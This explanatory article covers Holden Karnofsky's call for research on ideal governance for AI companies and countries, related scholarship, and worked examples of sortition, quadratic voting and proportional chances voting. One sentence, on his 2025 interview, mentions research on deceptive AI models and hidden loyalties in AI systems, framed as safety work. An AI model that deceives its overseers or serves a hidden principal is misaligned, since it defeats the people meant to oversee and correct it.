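# Holden Karnofsky's call for research on ideal governance

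## What Karnofsky asked and why

Ideal governance is Holden Karnofsky's name for the question of which governance system to set up when starting from scratch. By a governance system, he means the rules for who makes decisions, how those people get their positions, what limits them and how the rules themselves can change. Institutions usually write such rules into a constitution, charter or bylaws. In *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, Karnofsky (2022) asked the question about companies, nonprofits, informal associations and countries. He published the post that April on his blog, Cold Takes, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with one's time and money.

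Karnofsky wanted options far outside the systems of government that are already common. People usually compare those common systems with each other, such as the American presidency with European parliaments. He said he knew of little writing on his question beyond social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and asked readers to send him whatever he had missed.

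When Karnofsky called for this research in April 2022, he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a funder he had co-founded. The Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky* describes it as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. He had also served on the board of an AI organisation. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance. He stayed on the board until 2021, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025).

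### The structures he started from

In a standard corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors, with one vote per share. The board decides by majority and appoints a chief executive, who handles daily business. The articles of incorporation and bylaws serve as a constitution. Karnofsky thought this structure was poorly suited to a company that might build AI powerful enough to change the world permanently. By default, most shares go to the people and firms that put in money, so investors have the final say over decisions that also affect everyone else.

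A standard nonprofit has no shareholders. Its board answers to no one above it, and a bare majority of directors can do anything the law allows. This is a practical problem for an AI company because investors who get no say may not provide the large sums its work requires. Karnofsky also found the arrangement odd in itself and tried to explain why in a footnote.

Karnofsky wrote that most systems of governance have a sort of funnel. At the wide end are the people the institution is supposed to serve, such as a country's voters or a company's shareholders. They pay little attention to daily decisions but have the best claim to legitimacy. At the narrow end is a chief executive who is closely involved in daily decisions and accountable to somebody else. A nonprofit's funnel is very short. It begins with the board, which is often a fairly random mix of funders, advisers and people the founders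 liked. These directors tend to be neither very accountable nor very engaged, so they struggle to act when they should and can be erratic when they do. Karnofsky did not claim to know a better design. He thought the nonprofit was probably the best common structure for its purpose, and attributed the problem to nobody knowing who should fill the role that voters or shareholders normally have.

Some technology companies have founder control, in which one or two founders keep enough shares to outvote everyone else indefinitely. This puts the same person at both ends of Karnofsky's funnel. He called founder control essentially a dictatorship and wrote no more than a line about it.

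That leaves representative government. The American federal system divides authority among two chambers of Congress, a president and a supreme court, each with its own rules of appointment, under a constitution that is hard to amend. An AI company could in principle copy this structure and offer everyone in the world a vote. Karnofsky objects that a young company is small, needs to move quickly, and does work that hardly anyone outside knows about or understands, so a worldwide electorate would have little basis for its votes. He left open when and how the company should switch to such a system if its choices later come to affect all of humanity. This may be the hardest problem in the post, because he also believed that governance gets harder to change every year.

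One reader thought these deliberately simple sketches were too simple. In a reply to the forum copy of *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, an investor who had been a director of three private companies and a trustee of four nonprofits wrote that corporate boards answer to shareholders less than one would expect. Votes at annual meetings often do not bind the board, and boards can adopt "poison pills", which make a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive. The investor added that a nonprofit can have members who act a bit like shareholders, or a single member that is itself another organisation. So the law does allow a level above a nonprofit's board, but Karnofsky's puzzle remains because someone still has to decide who the members should be.

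### Three reasons for caring

Karnofsky's first reason was practical. Over several years he had spoken with the heads of more than three organisations that found every standard governance structure unsuitable. Their stakes were too high for shareholder control, yet they were too young and too specialised to set themselves up like a state. He wanted to send them to an expert who had read the literature, had written a good part of it, and could help them choose a structure, but he knew of no such person. Instead, he saw founders combining common parts with a few changes and hoping to sort things out later. He thought they were right to do so, given what was available, but it made him nervous. He did not name the organisations, so readers had to take his word that there was demand for such advice. He added that the largest technology companies might have a similar problem, since they had arguably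 grown more powerful than shareholder control was meant to handle.

Karnofsky also thought the research could influence how new countries are designed, though this was a longer shot. Existing states follow a handful of templates, and he suspected that this was linked to how little their policies vary. Several policies that many people expect to work very well, such as a land value tax and much freer immigration, have hardly been tried anywhere. New states will appear at some point, perhaps in space settlements or after old states collapse, but rarely, and by default their founders will copy what they know. If a body of research already existed, with some expert agreement on designs worth trying, and the founders listened, one of these new states might try something different and the rest of the world could learn from the result. Karnofsky gave this only a small probability and rested his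 case on the size of the potential gain.

He warned that his remaining reason would "veer off the rails". It comes from moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one gives some credence to several ethical theories that recommend very different things. Suppose someone deciding where to donate is 20% convinced that preventing human extinction matters overwhelmingly, and 80% convinced of a more common-sense ethics that points to some other cause. The most reasonable approach Karnofsky had seen was the moral parliament, in which the donor imagines a parliament with 20 delegates for the first view and 80 for the second, and does what it decides.

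Under ordinary majority rule, however, the 80 delegates win every vote, so the parliament gives the same answer as following one's favourite theory, which it was meant to avoid. The philosophers who worked on the idea therefore needed a new voting rule, proportional chances voting, under which a minority keeps some bargaining power. Karnofsky had doubts about that rule too, such as what happens if the losing side asks for the same vote again. But the episode supported his larger point. A person torn between ethical views faces roughly the same problem as a divided electorate, so he expected progress on governance to carry over to ethics. This reason for the research would hold even if no company or country ever adopted an unusual design.

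### Why the first choice matters, and what might matter more

Karnofsky described the choice of a governance system as in some sense a "one-time thing". People can amend the rules later, but only through the procedure that the existing rules lay down (violent revolution aside, as he noted for countries). Whoever holds power under the first version therefore has a say over every later one. Companies also become harder to redesign as they add investors, employees and partners, because each has something to lose from the change. One idea he listed to address this is a clause requiring an organisation to choose a new constitution every so many years, unless a supermajority blocks it.

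Karnofsky added a fairly serious caveat. He thought much of governance comes down to what sort of people are in charge and what habits and expectations they share, and that informal influence can make a system work differently in practice than on paper. The investor on the forum agreed, giving the example of a board chair who has far more sway than the other directors, though each has one vote. Karnofsky answered that formal rules still shape informal power, for example when a constitution sets out which principles each body is supposed to uphold. That is plausible, but he offered no cases to show how large the effect is.

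### The research he wanted

Karnofsky thought the subject should have a field of experts, and he described three kinds of work they might do. Some would collect and invent designs. He had come across quadratic voting, in which people can spend extra votes on the issues they care about most, and futarchy, in which prediction markets choose policies. He had found each one separately and had seen no sign of a wider field where he could browse all the ideas together.

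Others would build theory as economists do, starting from assumptions about who votes, what the voters know and how well they reason. They would define what it means to serve the voters' interests, then work out which structure does this best. Social choice theory offers possible definitions. Karnofsky had not seen anyone use similar methods on questions of structure, such as when two legislative chambers are better than one or ten, whether a senate should have 15, 100 or 500 members, and whether changing a constitution should require a simple majority, a two-thirds majority or consensus.

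The last sort was empirical, and he expected the most useful version to be "very qualitative". Researchers would gather reports from companies, co-operatives and shared houses that had tried something unusual, and record which problems came up and which did not. He was less interested in measuring how some feature of a board affects profits. Even lunch tables would count, and he gave his own as an example. At 13, he and his friends had written a constitution for theirs. As he half remembered it, a near-dictator took over each day, and the others could overrule him by supermajority. The preference for case studies fits his caveat about informal power, which a model built only from the written rules would miss.

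Karnofsky did not include ideal governance among the main entries in an earlier list, *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, which set out the problems he most wanted talented newcomers to take up. The closest entry is the question of how an AI company or a government should behave as it nears transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more. The 2022 post is instead about who should be in charge.

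### What he said and did afterwards

Karnofsky ended the post by promising to write more on the topic, whether or not readers sent him anything new. He does not seem to have written that follow-up, but he did return to the subject in February 2023 as part of general advice to AI companies. Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help* argues that these companies may one day need to act against their commercial interest, for instance by holding back a profitable but dangerous product, and that they should prepare for this. Under ordinary governance, shareholders could sue a company that held back.

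His first remedy was the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware, the most popular American state for incorporation, has offered the form since 2013. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the AI company's application to sell shares to the public, lists what directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific purpose in its certificate of incorporation. The form widens what directors may consider but does not by itself change who picks them, so shareholders who dislike a decision can still replace the board.

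For that reason the 2023 post also proposes taking the final say away from shareholders, for example by placing a for-profit company under the control of a nonprofit, and links to OpenAI as an example. Karnofsky also urged companies to invest in executives and board members who could make "the hard calls well". None of this is radical by the standard he set in 2022. Nonprofit control even brings back the short funnel that had bothered him then, now with a large business under it. Without the literature he had asked for, he did much as he had seen founders do and recommended familiar structures with a few changes.

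Karnofsky discloses a personal interest in two footnotes to the same post. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and is its president. She used to work at OpenAI and held equity in both companies. The 2022 post has no such notice, although its leading example was an AI company. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Karnofsky declined to give the exact amount of equity because he thought readers did not need it. The Anthropic holding has since become public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts it at about 241 million shares, including about 264,500 options and stock units belonging to her spouse, and values it at about $14.2 billion at the price of the latest private funding round. The co-founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

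Karnofsky later left Open Philanthropy, was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman report that he went to work on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its protocols for managing the risks of powerful models.

Six months into that job he gave a long interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, in which he listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on. The introduction gives five examples, including training deceptive models to study them and guarding against hidden loyalties in AI systems, but none concerns how a company is governed. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether financial pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's governance structures had disillusioned him. Karnofsky said he was "less positive" about unusual structures than he had been.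 He explained that around 2020, little else in AI safety had looked solid, and governance appealed to him because it is hard to undo. He had since come to give more weight to the ways an unusual structure can go wrong and provoke a backlash, and he now preferred cheap, practical safety measures that companies could try out and adjust. He still thought the structures were worth experimenting with, and said one experiment still running was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake that elects part of the company's board.

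Karnofsky has seen such arrangements from the inside at two companies, and his family's fortune depends largely on one of them. When Wiblin asked about the money, Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate" and told listeners to judge his reasons for themselves instead of trusting him.

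## Research that already existed and research that followed

Karnofsky argued for a new field partly because he had not found an existing one. He claimed only that he knew of little relevant research, but a good deal existed. Economists and political scientists had worked for decades on questions he listed as open, and business scholars had studied at least one unusual form of company ownership. Hardly any of this work was about organisations like the AI companies he had in mind, so its usefulness for his purposes depends largely on how far the findings apply to them.

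### Majorities, chambers and amendments

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how large a majority a group should require before it acts. They imagined a member choosing the rule without knowing which side of later votes they will be on. If k is the number of votes a proposal needs, the member faces two costs. E(k) is the expected cost to the member of harmful proposals that others pass. It falls as k rises and reaches zero at unanimity, since anyone can then block a proposal. D(k) is the cost of reaching agreement. It rises with k, and steeply near unanimity, where each member can hold out for a concession. The best rule is the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k).

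Here is a board of five with invented costs:

| Votes needed (k) | Cost of being outvoted, E(k) | Cost of agreeing, D(k) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With these numbers, the best rule is to require four of five to agree. Different numbers would favor a different rule, which was much of Buchanan and Tullock's point. They saw nothing special about a bare majority and expected people to want larger majorities for decisions that could hurt them badly.

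The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1969 that this way of counting favours doing nothing, because it includes the harm to a member from bad proposals that pass but not from good ones that fail. If blocked good proposals add 0, 2 and 5 to the same board's totals under the three rules, the totals become 8, 9 and 14, and a bare majority is best after all. For an AI company, much would depend on which decision counts as acting. A four-vote requirement makes the board more cautious if it applies to releasing a model, and less cautious if it applies to halting a release.

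A worse problem for Karnofsky's purposes is that both costs in the model fall on the people who vote, while he was worried about a company whose decisions affect everyone else. One could add the public's losses to E(k), but somebody would have to estimate them, and Buchanan and Tullock don't help decide who should.

In *The Size of National Assemblies* (1972), Rein Taagepera, another political scientist, had proposed a formula for how large an assembly should be. He assumed that the best size minimizes the number of conversations each member has to follow. If P politically active people elect S members, each member has P/S constituents to listen and talk to, which makes 2P/S channels. Each member also has to keep track of dealings between colleagues, who form about S²/2 pairs. The sum 2P/S + S²/2 is smallest when S³ = 2P. If about half the population is politically active, the assembly's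 size should be about the cube root of the population. A country of 343 million would have 700 members, compared with 435 in the US House of Representatives. A parliament for eight billion people would have 2,000.

Emmanuelle Auriol and Robert Gary-Bobo reached a different formula in *On the Optimal Number of Representatives* (2012). They treated representatives as something like a sample of the public, where a larger number gives a better picture of what people want but costs more. This makes the best number proportional to the square root of the population. They compared the formula with about 100 countries and concluded that the United States has too few representatives and France and Italy too many. So the theory Karnofsky asked for exists, but its answer depends on what one thinks representatives are for. Neither formula deals with his particular difficulty, an electorate that knows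 almost nothing about the work.

Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller's *The Core of the Constitution* (1987), which addresses whether to have one legislative chamber or two, is close to the research Karnofsky described. When a single chamber decides several issues together by majority rule, some majority nearly always prefers a different package of policies to the current one, so policy can keep shifting. If a change needs separate majorities in two chambers whose members want different things, some packages become safe, including bad ones, because no pair of majorities agrees on a replacement.

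Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied amendment rules in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). They called a constitution self-stable if a group voting under its rules would not change them. Suppose a five-member board decides everything by bare majority, and three cautious directors would rather require four votes. Those three can impose the new rule, and the other two can't reverse it. Barberà and Jackson proved that some groups have no self-stable constitution if the same threshold must apply to ordinary decisions and rule changes. If the two thresholds can differ, a self-stable constitution always exists. This result is relevant to the standard nonprofit, where Karnofsky disliked that a bare majority of directors could do anything. But a stable rule isn't necessarily a good one, and his own idea of periodically writing a fresh constitution assumes that stability can be the problem.

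Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied how long national constitutions written since 1789 have lasted. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), they estimated that a constitution typically lasts about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were reasonably easy to amend and if more groups had helped write them. New states are rare, as Karnofsky said, but existing ones replace their constitutions fairly often, so his second reason for the research may be less of a long shot than he supposed.

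### Case studies of commons and companies

The best model for the qualitative research Karnofsky wanted is probably the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. A commenter on his post recommended her. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that had managed a shared resource for centuries with others that had failed. The successes included irrigation systems around Valencia and mountain pastures in the Swiss village of Törbel. A 1517 rule in Törbel let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter, and neighbours could easily check whether someone had broken it.

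Ostrom found that the successful communities tended to share eight features, though their specific rules differed. The features included clear limits on who could use the resource, a say for most users in changing the rules, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás later reviewed 91 studies of such communities and found these principles well supported, though they reworded some.

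Ostrom deliberately kept to small cases, in which between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily on a resource within one country. They could see the pasture or the canal, and they could survive a few bad seasons while they corrected the rules. People affected by an AI company are everywhere and can't see what it is doing. If its founders are right about the stakes, the company may not get many chances to correct its rules. Her finding about monitors seems the most likely to apply, since a company can choose whom its inspectors answer to. Her broader result, that users should help write the rules, is open to the objection Karnofsky had already made to a worldwide vote.

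Karnofsky also asked whether anyone had systematically reviewed unusual structures tried by companies. Thomsen (2018) had done this for one such structure in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, which reviews the international evidence on companies owned by foundations. These companies are common in Northern Europe, above all in Denmark, and well-known examples include Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Typically, a founder gives the controlling shares to a foundation. Thomsen explains in a Danish article that heirs can then neither inherit the shares nor divide them up. The board has a duty to pursue the foundation's stated purpose, which often combines the long-term development of the company with grants to good causes.

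The research is older than that review. ECGI, a network of corporate governance scholars, lists a March 2013 paper by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*. They started from the puzzling finding in earlier studies that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as others, although nobody at the top stood to gain from the profits. They looked at more than a hundred such companies in Denmark and found that they did better where the foundation kept its distance, for example by having few people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. They suggested that more distant directors judge managers more as an owner would. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), also listed by ECGI and based on Danish data, found that these owners hold their stakes for longer, and that their companies borrow less and change managers less often.

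This is fairly direct evidence on the short funnel that bothered Karnofsky. Apparently, a board that answers to nobody can run a large business competently for decades, and a second board underneath helps. But these are correlations, and founders usually hand over companies that are already doing well. The studies also measure profit and stability, while an AI company would need to know whether its foundation will give up profit to prevent harm, which a brewery's foundation seldom has to do on a large scale. Thomsen, in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, credits the model with environmental and social benefits but warns that it needs exceptional leadership, which fits Karnofsky's caveat about people and habits.

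Scholars also disagree about how well nonprofit control of businesses is understood. In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, Eldar and Orberg (2025) write that the economic reasons for it remain poorly understood, even as it spreads to US companies such as Patagonia and OpenAI. They have since applied their analysis to AI in an op-ed. According to Copenhagen Business School, they see OpenAI's revised structure as increasingly similar to a European enterprise foundation, and Anthropic's as more centred on its mission.

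Hansmann's earlier book, *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), is about who should own a company. It covers farmers' co-operatives, mutual insurers and law partnerships as well as ordinary corporations. One of his main findings was that shared ownership works best when the owners want much the same thing. Investors mostly want a return, and partners in a law firm do similar work, so neither group spends too much effort fighting over policy. If a company belonged to "humanity", its owners' aims would differ far more widely, which suggests one reason why it is so hard to find a substitute for the shareholders a nonprofit lacks.

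### Replies from readers

The investor who had found Karnofsky's sketches of companies too simple wrote that companies had generally not tried unusual structures because such structures "aren't legally possible". That is too strong as a general rule, given what Danish law permits, but it explains some of the American pattern. Since 1969 US tax law has generally kept private foundations from holding more than a fifth of a company's voting shares, and Congress made a narrow exception only in 2018. Nonprofits can control companies in other ways, such as through a power to appoint the board, which Eldar and Orberg count as control. Still, a catalogue of designs would be of limited use to a founder unless it included a lawyer's note on where each design is legally available.

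The investor also observed that British nonprofits usually choose directors for their expertise, while many American boards consist of donors and fundraisers, though the law does not require this difference. If that is right, part of what Karnofsky disliked about nonprofit boards is an American custom that a founder could choose not to follow.

Another commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that people who study better governance pay too much attention to voting. The commenter compared them to animal charities that focus on pets, which people see every day, although far more animals suffer on farms. The commenter thought that constitutions, independent courts, how leaders pick ministers and the ability to remove corrupt ones might matter more, but had never seen anyone try to rank them. One reader replied with a guess that voting gets the attention because solving it might solve the rest.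 The complaint seems a fair criticism of Karnofsky's list, which is largely about who votes and how. It applies equally to Buchanan and Tullock, since an ideal voting threshold is not much use to a board that can't find out what the chief executive is doing.

The same commenter suggested that AI companies learn from civil nuclear power, where international bodies, national regulators and operators all work to prevent one unlikely disaster. The commenter thought they did this surprisingly well, but granted that engineers understand reactors better than AI. Much of a nuclear plant's safety comes from inspectors with legal powers over the operator, whereas Karnofsky was asking how a company should govern itself, perhaps before any such inspectors exist.

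Some readers shared Karnofsky's impression that the topic was neglected. One with a long-standing interest in improving governance knew of no research that evaluated how well different governance models work. This reader hoped to study online organisations that record their votes and decisions on a blockchain. Another reader pointed to CommunityRule, a toolkit with eight templates, including juries, petitions and rule by consensus, each with short case studies. The toolkit comes close to the browsable collection Karnofsky had wanted, but on the scale of clubs and online communities.

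### Ideal governance for AI

Four years before the post, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed research on a similar question, which he called "AI ideal governance". Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, divided research on the subject into technical possibilities, politics and ideal governance, which asks what institutions people would build if they could cooperate well enough. It would cover the constitutional foundation, who may decide what, and which voting rules to use. That is close to Karnofsky's definition of a governance system, although Dafoe was mainly concerned with global arrangements for AI. Dafoe also wanted to put good principles into institutions early, while the stakes were still low. For example, people might agree to share future wealth before they know who will have it.

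Dafoe described this as the least developed part of the agenda and of the field, but he drew a different conclusion from the neglect than Karnofsky did. He argued that building institutions to govern a community is a core problem of political science and political economy, so AI researchers should learn from those disciplines and recruit from them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". In his view, the neglected work was applying that knowledge to AI, which fits the evidence better than Karnofsky's account does. Dafoe especially thanks Karnofsky, among others, so Karnofsky had probably come across the agenda, though a few pages of questions would not have replaced the adviser his founders needed.

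In 2022, Rory Gillis took up Dafoe's term in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum that defended AI ideal governance against three charges. Critics call such theories dangerous because they impose one way of life on everybody, or because people use an appealing goal to justify harmful means. Gillis answered that a design for institutions can leave people's private lives alone, and that people can revise an ideal as they work towards it. An informal poll by Karnofsky had found that a utopia built around personal freedom was much more popular than less liberal ones.

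Gillis addressed the objection that ideals demotivate people by making the present look hopeless or by sounding odd. Gillis replied that hope motivates some people more than fear of extinction does, but admitted having no real answer for theories that are too strange. Gillis used the example of work to answer the objection that ideals are useless in practice. Someone who wants AI to take over only the dull jobs should favour systems that assist people, while someone who wants it to take over all jobs should be thinking about a universal basic income. Choosing between these ideals therefore affects policy now, even if nobody can predict how AI will develop.

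One commenter argued that any detailed account of a world after transformative AI will look bizarre, just as a modern democracy would have to a medieval monk, and that this could lose AI safety some of the respect it was struggling to win. Questions about the near future, such as how to make an AI company's board serve the common interest, don't have this problem, but the commenter thought existing institutes were already working on them. Gillis conceded that he had taken the issue too lightly. The objection weakens Karnofsky's hopes for space settlements more than his practical reason for the research, which is about boards and charters.

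Another reader accepted that ideal theories have some use, but pointed out that this doesn't show anyone should work on them instead of applied AI policy. Gillis agreed that this was the next question to settle, and had only wanted to show that the approach was not irrelevant. Karnofsky's post has the same gap, since it explains why the research would be valuable but doesn't compare it with other work the same people could do.

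Gillis also published a list of questions for people unsure where to start. Some are historical, such as why attempts to build a particular utopia failed, and one is whether people would have any fun living under the proposed design. Effective Thesis' *Governance of artificial intelligence*, a guide to thesis topics last updated in October 2022, mentions what ideal AI governance would look like as one of the field's broad questions. This is Dafoe's question rather than Karnofsky's more general one about any new institution.

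*Some AI governance research ideas*, a 2021 Centre for the Governance of AI list for junior researchers, predates Karnofsky's post and is the closest match to his interest in companies. It suggested research that could help someone in control of a company like Google decide which self-governance mechanisms to set up before a period of radical technological change. Later lists focus more on checking arrangements that companies already have. Barnard and Robertson's *AI governance and strategy* asks for cases in which a company's ethics board plausibly prevented harm. Jaime and Teun, of the European Network for AI Safety, propose comparing AI companies on criteria that include outside audits of their governance.

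More recent work on states and international bodies has mostly come from people worried about how fast AI might change the world. *Project Ideas* (2024, updated May 2025), from the research group Forethought, suggests that once AI reaches some level of capability, the world should call a constitutional convention to decide how to proceed. The convention would have a thousand delegates, drawn from countries in proportion to population, and they would use approval voting, in which each person can support any number of options. The first round would last a year. The proposal does not specify whether governments or a lottery would pick the delegates, though the two methods would produce very different conventions. With one seat for about every eight million people, many small countries would get no delegate.

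Forethought also asks what should happen to "one person, one vote" if making a new digital person becomes as easy as copying software. A commenter raised much the same problem with Karnofsky in 2022, noting that democracies have always relied on new voters being slow and expensive to produce. Companies avoid the problem by giving votes to shares instead of people, but that is the rule Karnofsky wanted to get away from.

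Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Its members' votes were based on their investment, which depended on how much they used the system. The model is attractive because powerful states joined, but a state that invested little had little say, however much the technology affected it.

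## How the proposed voting and selection methods work

Karnofsky's list includes stranger arrangements than Intelsat's, such as sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot), quadratic voting, proportional chances voting and futarchy. People have tried each of these or something similar, though mostly where little was at stake.

### Sortition

In a large election one vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to spend weeks studying the candidates. Sortition has a randomly chosen group decide instead, one small enough for each vote to matter. Karnofsky's example was to pick 1,000 Americans at random, give them several months to consider their choice, perhaps on full-time pay, and let them elect the president.

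A true random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If half the country favours a candidate, between 47% and 53% of the sample will favour that candidate about 95 times in 100. That is accurate enough for most questions, but presidential elections are often close. If 51% of the country preferred one candidate, about one sample in four would start out with a majority for the other. The margin grows as the group shrinks, to roughly 15 points for 40 people.

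Organisers of real panels don't get a true random sample, because most people they invite say no. Instead, they invite a large random sample, and an algorithm draws the panel from those who volunteer, subject to quotas for characteristics such as sex and education (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026, *Maximally Random Sortition*). If half of a city's adults have a degree, but graduates are three times as likely to volunteer, a pool of 100 volunteers would contain 75 graduates and 25 others. If the panel needs ten of each, every graduate in the pool has a 13% chance of a seat and everyone else has a 40% chance.

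So the organisers cannot have both a balanced panel and equal chances. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, designed algorithms that keep the chances as close to equal as the quotas allow, and organisers now use them widely. De Azevedo and Gölz object that these algorithms choose among only a few possible panels, so one volunteer's selection can depend heavily on another's. Their own method gives the same result as drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Some panelists also drop out around the first day. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, try to choose a panel that will stay roughly balanced without them.

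Quotas also correct only for the traits organisers measure. In one of the British surveys reported in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), 1,151 people repeatedly chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. For a general assembly, political alignment mattered by far the most. A panel with the right mix of ages and sexes could therefore still look unrepresentative to the public.

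A recent assembly on AI shows how few of the people invited may volunteer. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire, 177 of those were willing to attend for four days, and 40 took part over two weekends in November 2025. The organisers set each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group closer to their targets.

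| | Answered the survey (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-leaning (8 to 10 on a 0–10 scale), of those who gave a position | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The weighted draw corrected part of the skew among volunteers, but it could not correct for the 6,266 people who never replied. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical topic put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI, an important group for an assembly on AI to include.

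The participants wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They left with a more favourable view of AI than they had arrived with. Learning about the subject may have this effect, but the assembly had no comparison group, and the professor who introduced the subject came from the AI Center itself. Whoever picks the speakers has some influence over any such panel, though participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, was better designed to detect the effect of learning because it compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67.

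The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has also worked with companies. In its *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in November 2025, in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other firms. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier uses in medicine and finance if there were safeguards, such as requiring users' approval before an agent completes an action.

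All these panels were advisory. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion did lead to constitutional change, but only after referendums. Karnofsky's panel of a thousand would have the final say, so lobbyists would have far more reason to target its members than to target 40 people writing proposals. A random draw makes it hard to bribe the panel beforehand, because nobody knows who will be on it, but it gives no protection during the months of study that follow.

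### Quadratic voting

An ordinary vote counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. In quadratic voting, each person gets a budget of credits to spend across several issues, and casting k votes on an issue costs k² credits. With 100 credits, a voter can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 votes on each of four issues.

The quadratic price is meant to make people reveal how much they care about each issue. The first vote on an issue costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more, the third 5 more, and the tenth 19 more. If every vote cost the same, a voter would do best to spend all their credits on the issue they care about most. Under the quadratic price, extra votes on that issue soon become so expensive that the credits are better spent on other issues. Someone who cares twice as much about one issue as another should buy about twice as many votes on it, as long as a vote is equally likely to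 matter on both.

Suppose five colleagues are voting on whether to move offices, along with several other questions. Three mildly want to move and buy 2 votes each, while the other two would hate to move and buy 5 each. The move loses by 10 votes to 6, although a majority wanted it. The two opponents have spent 25 credits each, so they have less to spend on the other questions.

Collusion undermines quadratic voting. Suppose four voters have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different issue. Acting separately, each can buy 10 votes on their own issue. If they instead agree to buy 5 votes each on all four issues, every issue gets 20 votes for the same total number of credits. One person can do the same with fake identities. Splitting 100 credits among four accounts buys 20 votes on a single issue instead of 10, and splitting them among a hundred accounts buys 100. A quadratic vote therefore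 needs reliable identity checks and some way to discourage deals. Secret ballots help because voters who make a deal can't verify that the others kept it.

The best-known political test of the method took place in Colorado, where Democrats in the state's House of Representatives used it in 2019 to rank more than 100 bills competing for limited money. Each legislator had 100 credits, and a bill on equal pay came first with 60 votes. This is decent evidence that busy politicians can follow the rules, but a single ranking can't show whether they avoided making deals, or whether they chose better than they would have by a show of hands. *Governance and Epistemics resources*, an unsigned set of notes on voting methods, also points out that somebody must first set the list of options and the budget. That person has a lot of power, because adding a tempting item draws credits away from the others.

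### Proportional chances voting and the moral parliament

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, proposed proportional chances voting for the moral parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. In their example, a woman called Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork.

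If Kira follows the view she finds most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

The voting rule produces this compromise. The delegates first bargain, and may trade votes or propose new options. Each delegate then votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

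Karnofsky illustrated the rule with a parliament split 70 to 30 over a bill, which gives the bill a 70% chance of passing. Suppose the bill is worth 100 to each supporter if it passes and nothing if it fails, so its expected value is 70. An amendment would lower the bill's value to 95 but win over 10 opponents. The chance of passing would rise to 80% and the expected value to 0.8 × 95 = 76, so the majority would accept. It would accept any amendment that won those 10 votes and left the bill worth more than 87.5. Under majority rule, it would refuse, because the original bill would be certain to pass and give each supporter the full 100.

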